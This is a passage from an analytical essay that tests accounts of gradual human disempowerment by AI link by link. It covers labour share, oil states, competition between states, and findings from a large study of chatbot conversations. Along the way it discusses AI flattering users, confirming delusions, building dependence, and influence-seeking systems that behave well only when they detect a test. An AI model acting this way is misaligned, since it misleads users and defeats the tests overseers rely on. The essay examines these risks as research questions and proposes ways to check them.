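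Resilience is attractive when we can't predict particulars because one measure can help against several different failures. Suppose a benefits office could fail in four ways. Each has a 5% chance and would cost £10 million. A measure that completely prevents one of the failures saves £500,000 on average (5% of £10 million). Keeping enough trained staff to decide claims by hand might instead halve the cost of all four, which saves

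4 × 5% × ½ × £10 million = £1 million.

The office is better off keeping the staff, even if nobody knows which failure is coming. But if each failure has only a 1% chance, the staff save £200,000 on average, which may be less than their wages. Resilience can make up for not knowing which failure will happen, but the office still needs to estimate how likely the failures are.

It also works best against harm that people notice. If a supplier's software stops working, the office knows the same day and can call on its staff. If the AI system is quietly rejecting complicated claims while the official figures improve, the staff will be of little use until somebody checks whether claimants are getting what the law promises them. Nobody will know to check this without having thought about how the system might go wrong. In a broad decline, the institutions that should organise the recovery may be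 failing as well.

Uncertainty alone does not favour resilience over stricter measures either. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects, which would give institutions time to adapt. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises an earlier argument from the same school that drastic action against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. But if AI systems became dangerous faster than institutions could respond, a society that had relied on recovering afterwards would regret not restricting them earlier. To choose between these policies, people need a view about how fast AI will change things and what will slow it down.

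### Which way the precedent points

If nobody could have foreseen what industrialization would do, that would be equally true whether AI is going to improve institutions or ruin them, so it should not change the relative odds of the two outcomes. It is still a good reason to distrust very confident predictions, including Cowen's prediction that the benefits will be much larger than the harm.

The outcomes of past transformations are slightly more informative than whether anyone foresaw them. Industrialization eventually made most people in industrializing countries much richer, which is some reason for hope about the long run, but what happened to the handloom weavers is a reason to worry about the next few decades. These are only a few cases, and they are a guide to AI only if the same causes are at work. British wages eventually rose partly because industry still needed workers. An optimist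 has to explain why that need would continue or what would replace it, and a pessimist has to explain why it would end and why nothing else would protect people.

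## Do accounts of AI-driven decline name mechanisms that can be checked?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is the fullest attempt so far to explain why society might stop needing people and why nothing else would then protect them. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so a government that treats its people too badly damages itself.

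Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, this protection disappears. Deliberate steering also gets weaker, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### The chain for the state

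The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. The part about the state is the easiest to test, because some governments already depend very little on taxing their people. It runs roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it works better and costs less, and because those who refuse fall behind their rivals.
2. AI produces more of the country's income, so the government gets more of its revenue from AI profits and less from people's work.
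3. AI also takes over from soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom might have refused to carry out a cruel order.
4. The government now loses less by neglecting people's education or ignoring their protests, which AI surveillance makes easier to stop.
5. Elections continue, but the government takes less notice of voters and finds it cheaper to take away their rights.

This account names a cause and the channels through which it works, which is the first thing a forecaster should provide. It also states a clear condition, that AI can replace people in almost every role.

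Kulveit and colleagues say that a country some way down this path might have less crime, less petty corruption, better public services and a fast-growing economy. These early effects are a weakness in the account, because a country that AI was simply improving would show them too. We therefore can't test the account by asking whether people seem to be doing well, and have to check each link in the proposed mechanism.

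### Is AI replacing human work?

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the share of American GDP that goes to workers has stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI replaces human work, this share should gradually fall towards zero.

A smaller fall would be hard to interpret, because something other than today's AI can clearly lower labour's share a lot. By the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers businesses outside farming, the share fell from roughly 63% in 2000 to roughly 56% in 2011, long before companies had chatbots. A new fall would support the first link only if it were larger in the industries that used AI most. Such figures also take a long time to confirm, as the dispute between Allen and Crafts about the nineteenth century shows.

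Wages are no better as an early warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them. In that model, wage figures would look reassuring until late in the process.

Many economists doubt that people would become unemployable. Even if AI were better at everything, companies could still gain by giving people the tasks at which they were least bad and using AI for the rest. Duvenaud accepts this in his interview with Wiblin for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but he thinks the trouble of dealing with people could cancel the gain. If a person's work is worth £5 an hour, but checking it and waiting for it costs the company £6, the company would lose money even if the person worked for free. Duvenaud compares this to hiring 12-year-olds, whom companies wouldn't want even at a dollar an hour.

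Researchers can test his argument by checking whether a person working with AI does worse than AI alone in a growing number of jobs. This is a better test than the unemployment rate, which also rises in ordinary recessions. If people kept adding something useful as AI improved, the first link would look weak.

### What oil shows about taxes

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by oil, as an illustration. The argument is that a government that doesn't need to tax its people gives them less reason to take part in politics, and that it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether this is true.

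In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a scale from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences, including income and religion. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

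Ross also tested the mechanisms and found some support for three of them. Oil-rich governments taxed people lightly and spent freely, which reduced the pressure for democracy. They could also afford larger security forces. And oil made countries richer without moving many people into the industrial and office jobs that tend to make them demand a say in government.

Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that this kind of comparison is misleading. Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil, and a researcher can't allow for all of them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and asked whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in some of their tests more reliance on resources went with more democracy.

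Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that most of this history can't be used to test the idea. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the money from oil in developing countries. Then governments took control of the industry and collected the money themselves. When Ross and Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had held back democracy since about 1980.

I would be rash to treat the matter as closed, but their reply does make the link more precise.

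The mechanism depends on who collects the oil money, not on whether a country has oil. The same should apply to AI, since a government would still have to tax its own people if the profits went to companies abroad.

The evidence is also mostly about whether oil stops autocracies from becoming democratic, while people who worry about AI usually have existing democracies in mind. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Duvenaud contrasts it with Saudi Arabia, where members of a privileged class hold comfortable make-work jobs and risk losing them if they cause trouble. But Norway is a weak test, because it still taxes its people heavily and needs their work.

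Even Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers and police. We can therefore learn from oil about lost tax revenue, but very little about step 3, which has no precedent. If AI replaced the security forces too, the effect on representation could be much larger than any effect oil has had.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful, and treats the unforeseeability of change as a reason to expect that institutions will cope. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but democratic governments built welfare states that helped the people whom growth would have left behind. The paper says the details of their response "would have been impossible to predict in advance".

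Kulveit and colleagues explain the same history differently. They argue that governments made concessions because they needed workers and soldiers. Duvenaud gives the example of Prussia. Drawing on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, he says that Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers, and that the elite went along reluctantly.

These explanations predict different treatment for people the state did not need. If governments helped people only because they needed them, they should have done little for those who could neither work nor fight. Yet in 1908 Britain introduced pensions for poor people over 70. This doesn't settle the question, because the pensioners had children who worked and voted, but historians could look for similar cases.

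### Would competition force governments to neglect people?

A government might keep serving people it no longer needed because its leaders wanted to or the law required it. The decline would then continue only if competition put such governments at a disadvantage.

*Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors, turns this idea into a model. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people, explains the model. In it, every way of organising a society provides some level of welfare and makes the state more or less competitive, and states that are not competitive enough don't survive. A new technology can make a new kind of society possible, and if that society is highly competitive, other states may have to copy it, whatever it does to their citizens.

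Suppose a society survives only if its competitiveness is within 2 points of the leader's. A society that educates its people and gives them rights scores 8 for welfare and 6 for competitiveness. One that keeps its people poor and ignorant scores 3 for both, so it fails. Then AI makes possible a society that ignores its people and scores 2 for welfare and 9 for competitiveness. The first society is now 3 points behind and has to change or fail. Technology can also favour societies with higher welfare, as muskets did if Dafoe is right about Prussia.

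MacInnes presented related work with Dafoe at a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped to organise. The next speaker, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI, answered him. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that states can keep protecting their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, for example if only two states are competing. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls his talk "a direct rebuttal". Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours he was delighted that someone had taken "a position clear enough to be rebutted".

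A standard calculation, much simpler than either model, shows what such a disagreement can depend on. Each year, two states choose whether to protect their citizens or to cut support for them and spend the money on competing. If both protect, each state gets 3 points. If both cut, each gets 1. If only one cuts, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A state that cuts first gains 2 points that year. But if its rival then cuts as well, and neither ever goes back, it loses 2 points in every later year. If *p* is the chance that the contest continues for another year, protecting citizens is at least as good as cutting when

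3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is at least ½. So two purely selfish states can both go on protecting their citizens, as long as they expect to keep meeting.

This stops working if one year's advantage is enough to defeat the other state for good, because nobody is left to retaliate. It is also harder with many states, which have to notice who cut first and agree on a response. People who disagree about competition could therefore study the narrower question of whether a lead in AI would be temporary or permanent. The call for a further workshop in May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still asked what political equilibrium would look like once people were no longer necessary.

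### How would shareholders and voters lose control?

The commenter who wanted an existence proof found it plausible that most people would lose power, but could not see how everyone would. The commenter thought three conditions would probably hold: AI systems rarely tell their owners outrageous lies, they don't get strong rights such as the right to own property, and no world-threatening war breaks out. Under those conditions, shareholders would still receive the profits and could change what their AI systems did, and politicians could change any system with obviously terrible results.

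A co-author of the paper replied that serious decline didn't require any of these conditions to fail completely. Companies already do a lot of harm through clever manipulation that stops short of lying, and many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. If a chief executive noticed the company doing something harmful to keep up with its rivals and put an end to it, the rivals could still carry on. The co-author expected the condition about AI rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push people to let AI make decisions.

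The commenter was not convinced, and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power when they already get paid without knowing much about their companies. The commenter also asked why a politician wouldn't win an election by promising to stop the state from building gold statues for AI while people starved.

The commenter seems right about shareholders, because they can fail to understand a company without losing its profits. But the author did say which safeguard would fail first, and others can check whether companies let AI systems spend money or sign contracts without approval, and whether any court lets an AI system keep property. If AI did most of the work for many years and people still controlled spending, contracts and property, that would count against this part of the account.

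Tom Davidson goes through the whole paper in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but says that all income would come from capital, which people own. Even if AI systems earned wages, he argues, companies could keep making more systems until the wages barely covered the cost of running them. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

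Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose their influence while a small elite kept theirs. He thinks that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its owners want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He thinks the few dozen people in charge would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would find it easy enough to cooperate.

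He then tries to build the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, spread across several rival blocs. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell more of those. People who use these systems come to believe that it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects, because the belief justifies what they are already doing. Those who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

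Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. It is close to the simple scenario the commenter had asked for, and researchers can easily check its first step, that customers leave truthful systems for flattering ones. But it depends on AI being slightly misaligned, so it doesn't show that people would lose control of systems that served them faithfully.

Duvenaud conceded to 80,000 Hours that he doesn't have a "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting "some small rent" from the AI economy forever, and he called this one of the fuzzier parts of the account. But he still thinks people would be very vulnerable if they owned an economy that they neither ran nor understood. He expects a long comfortable period first, then danger when land, energy or something else becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

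He also says that any particular scenario sounds far-fetched because the events are so far in the future. That is a fair excuse for being vague about the final struggle over land, but not about what happens to taxes, jobs and police forces before then.

Voters without jobs would have no work to withhold, but they would have plenty of time to protest and AI to help them organise. When Wiblin pointed this out, Duvenaud replied that protest would become so disruptive that governments would have to suppress it. Perhaps they would, but effective protest might also win concessions. If both outcomes fit the forecast, neither is evidence for it, so Duvenaud would need to say in advance when a government will give in and when it will crack down.

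### Culture

The argument about culture is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues say that ideas used to need people to spread them, so ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other, a harmful idea could survive without people.

Duvenaud's main example is GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI tried to retire in 2025. Many users had formed intense relationships with it, and they complained so loudly that the company kept it available. Duvenaud admits that this isn't an example of people losing power, because they wanted the model and got it. The case better fits Davidson's objection that people with money will go on deciding which culture succeeds, even if AI makes all of it, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish.

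One useful sign would be ideas that spread widely among AI systems although hardly any people wanted them. Counting the songs and articles AI produces won't settle the dispute, since both sides expect that number to grow. Kulveit and colleagues offer one small example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about it online, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies easily slipped into the same behaviour. The harm was minor, and people were still in control, since companies now usually train the behaviour out.

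### What has anyone measured?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several things, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Complicated laws are a poor sign by themselves, because many laws were already complicated before AI.

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time of the study. Two other authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

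The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, such as Claude confirming a delusion or making many of a user's important decisions.

One AI model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

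| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |

Some users sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, writing "It wasn't me." About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

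Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common. But people choose whether to leave a rating, and their reasons may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

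These figures are weak evidence of whether society is in decline. Under the study's definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values, and losing a job to AI wouldn't count as disempowerment. The rate could therefore be zero in a country where people had lost all their influence, and high in one where they still ran everything.

Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI competes with people directly. They suggest that if the teams win because they are faster, and AI has shaped their judgements, more and more important work could stop reflecting what people value. To test this, researchers would need to follow teams at work for months or years and compare their decisions with those of people working without AI.

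Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how one person might come to rely on an AI adviser. Let *r* be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, some reliance fades and the adviser's messages build up more:

next *r* = (1 − *d*) × *r* + *c* × (1 − *r*),

where *d* is the rate of fading and *c* is how strongly the messages encourage reliance. If *d* is 5% and *c* is 10%, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice 37% of the time after five rounds, and eventually about two-thirds of the time.

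An adviser that builds reliance loses some reward at first and gains from it only later. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. That threshold is specific to the example, but the model implies that chatbots with long memories have more incentive to make people dependent than those that forget each conversation. Researchers could test this by comparing the two. Oberman has no data yet, and the model covers one person rather than a society.

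### The two accounts, link by link

The table below applies the same questions to each part of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The last column follows from the argument.

| Link | What the account states | What people can observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Competition makes companies and governments replace people | Labour's share of income in industries that use a lot of AI | The share holds up there as AI becomes cheap and very capable |
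| Taxes | AI profits replace people's earnings as a source of revenue | The share of revenue that comes from taxing work | Governments still rely on taxing work after widespread automation |
| Service | AI replaces soldiers, police and officials | How many people must cooperate to carry out an order | Governments keep people in these roles although AI does them better |
| Representation | Governments neglect people they don't need | Whether rights and services get worse first where governments need people least | Democracies that live on AI profits represent people as well as others do |
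| Competition | States that protect people fall behind | How such states perform against their rivals | They keep up, or agree on limits and respect them |
| Ownership | AI gains control of resources that people own | AI systems that hold property or spend without approval | People keep the profits and can reverse decisions long after AI does most of the work |
| Culture | Ideas no longer need people in order to spread | Ideas that spread among AI systems with little human demand | People's tastes still decide what spreads |

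Most of these observations would look the same if power were passing to a small elite, as Davidson expects. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to study the people at the top. If a president or chief executive can still reverse an important AI decision and survive the consequences, power has become concentrated. If none of them can, the more extreme claim looks more plausible.

Christiano's 2019 story about proxies is much shorter, but some of its causal steps are easier to check. They don't require AI to replace nearly everyone, so researchers can look for them in existing institutions. Sharma and colleagues' data allow a small test, because a user's thumbs-up is a proxy for whether Claude helped. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, and so did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. When users had acted against their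 values, often with signs of regret, approval was well below average. Approval was a less reliable proxy when users hadn't noticed the harm, much as Christiano would expect.

The next link, that optimizing harder for a proxy makes the harm worse, found less support when tested. The proxy in this test was a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would like best. Companies use such models in training chatbots. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers did not change much how often the chosen answer was disempowering.

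The later steps in Christiano's account are vaguer, but researchers could check whether fixing bad proxies is becoming too complex for people. They could record how long people take to discover and fix a misleading proxy, and how often they need AI to do it.

| Link in Christiano's account | What people can observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies stop matching what people want | Gaps between official figures and independent checks | The gaps don't grow where institutions use more AI |
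| Optimising harder makes the gap worse | Results before and after training on the proxy | Harder optimisation leaves the harm unchanged, as in the test above |
| Repairs become too complex for people | The time people take to find and fix a bad measure | People keep finding and fixing them just as quickly |
| Competition stops anyone from slowing down | What happens to states that restrict AI | They restrict it and keep up with their rivals |
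| Influence-seeking systems pass screening | Systems that behave well only when they detect a test | Tests that systems can't detect find no such behaviour |
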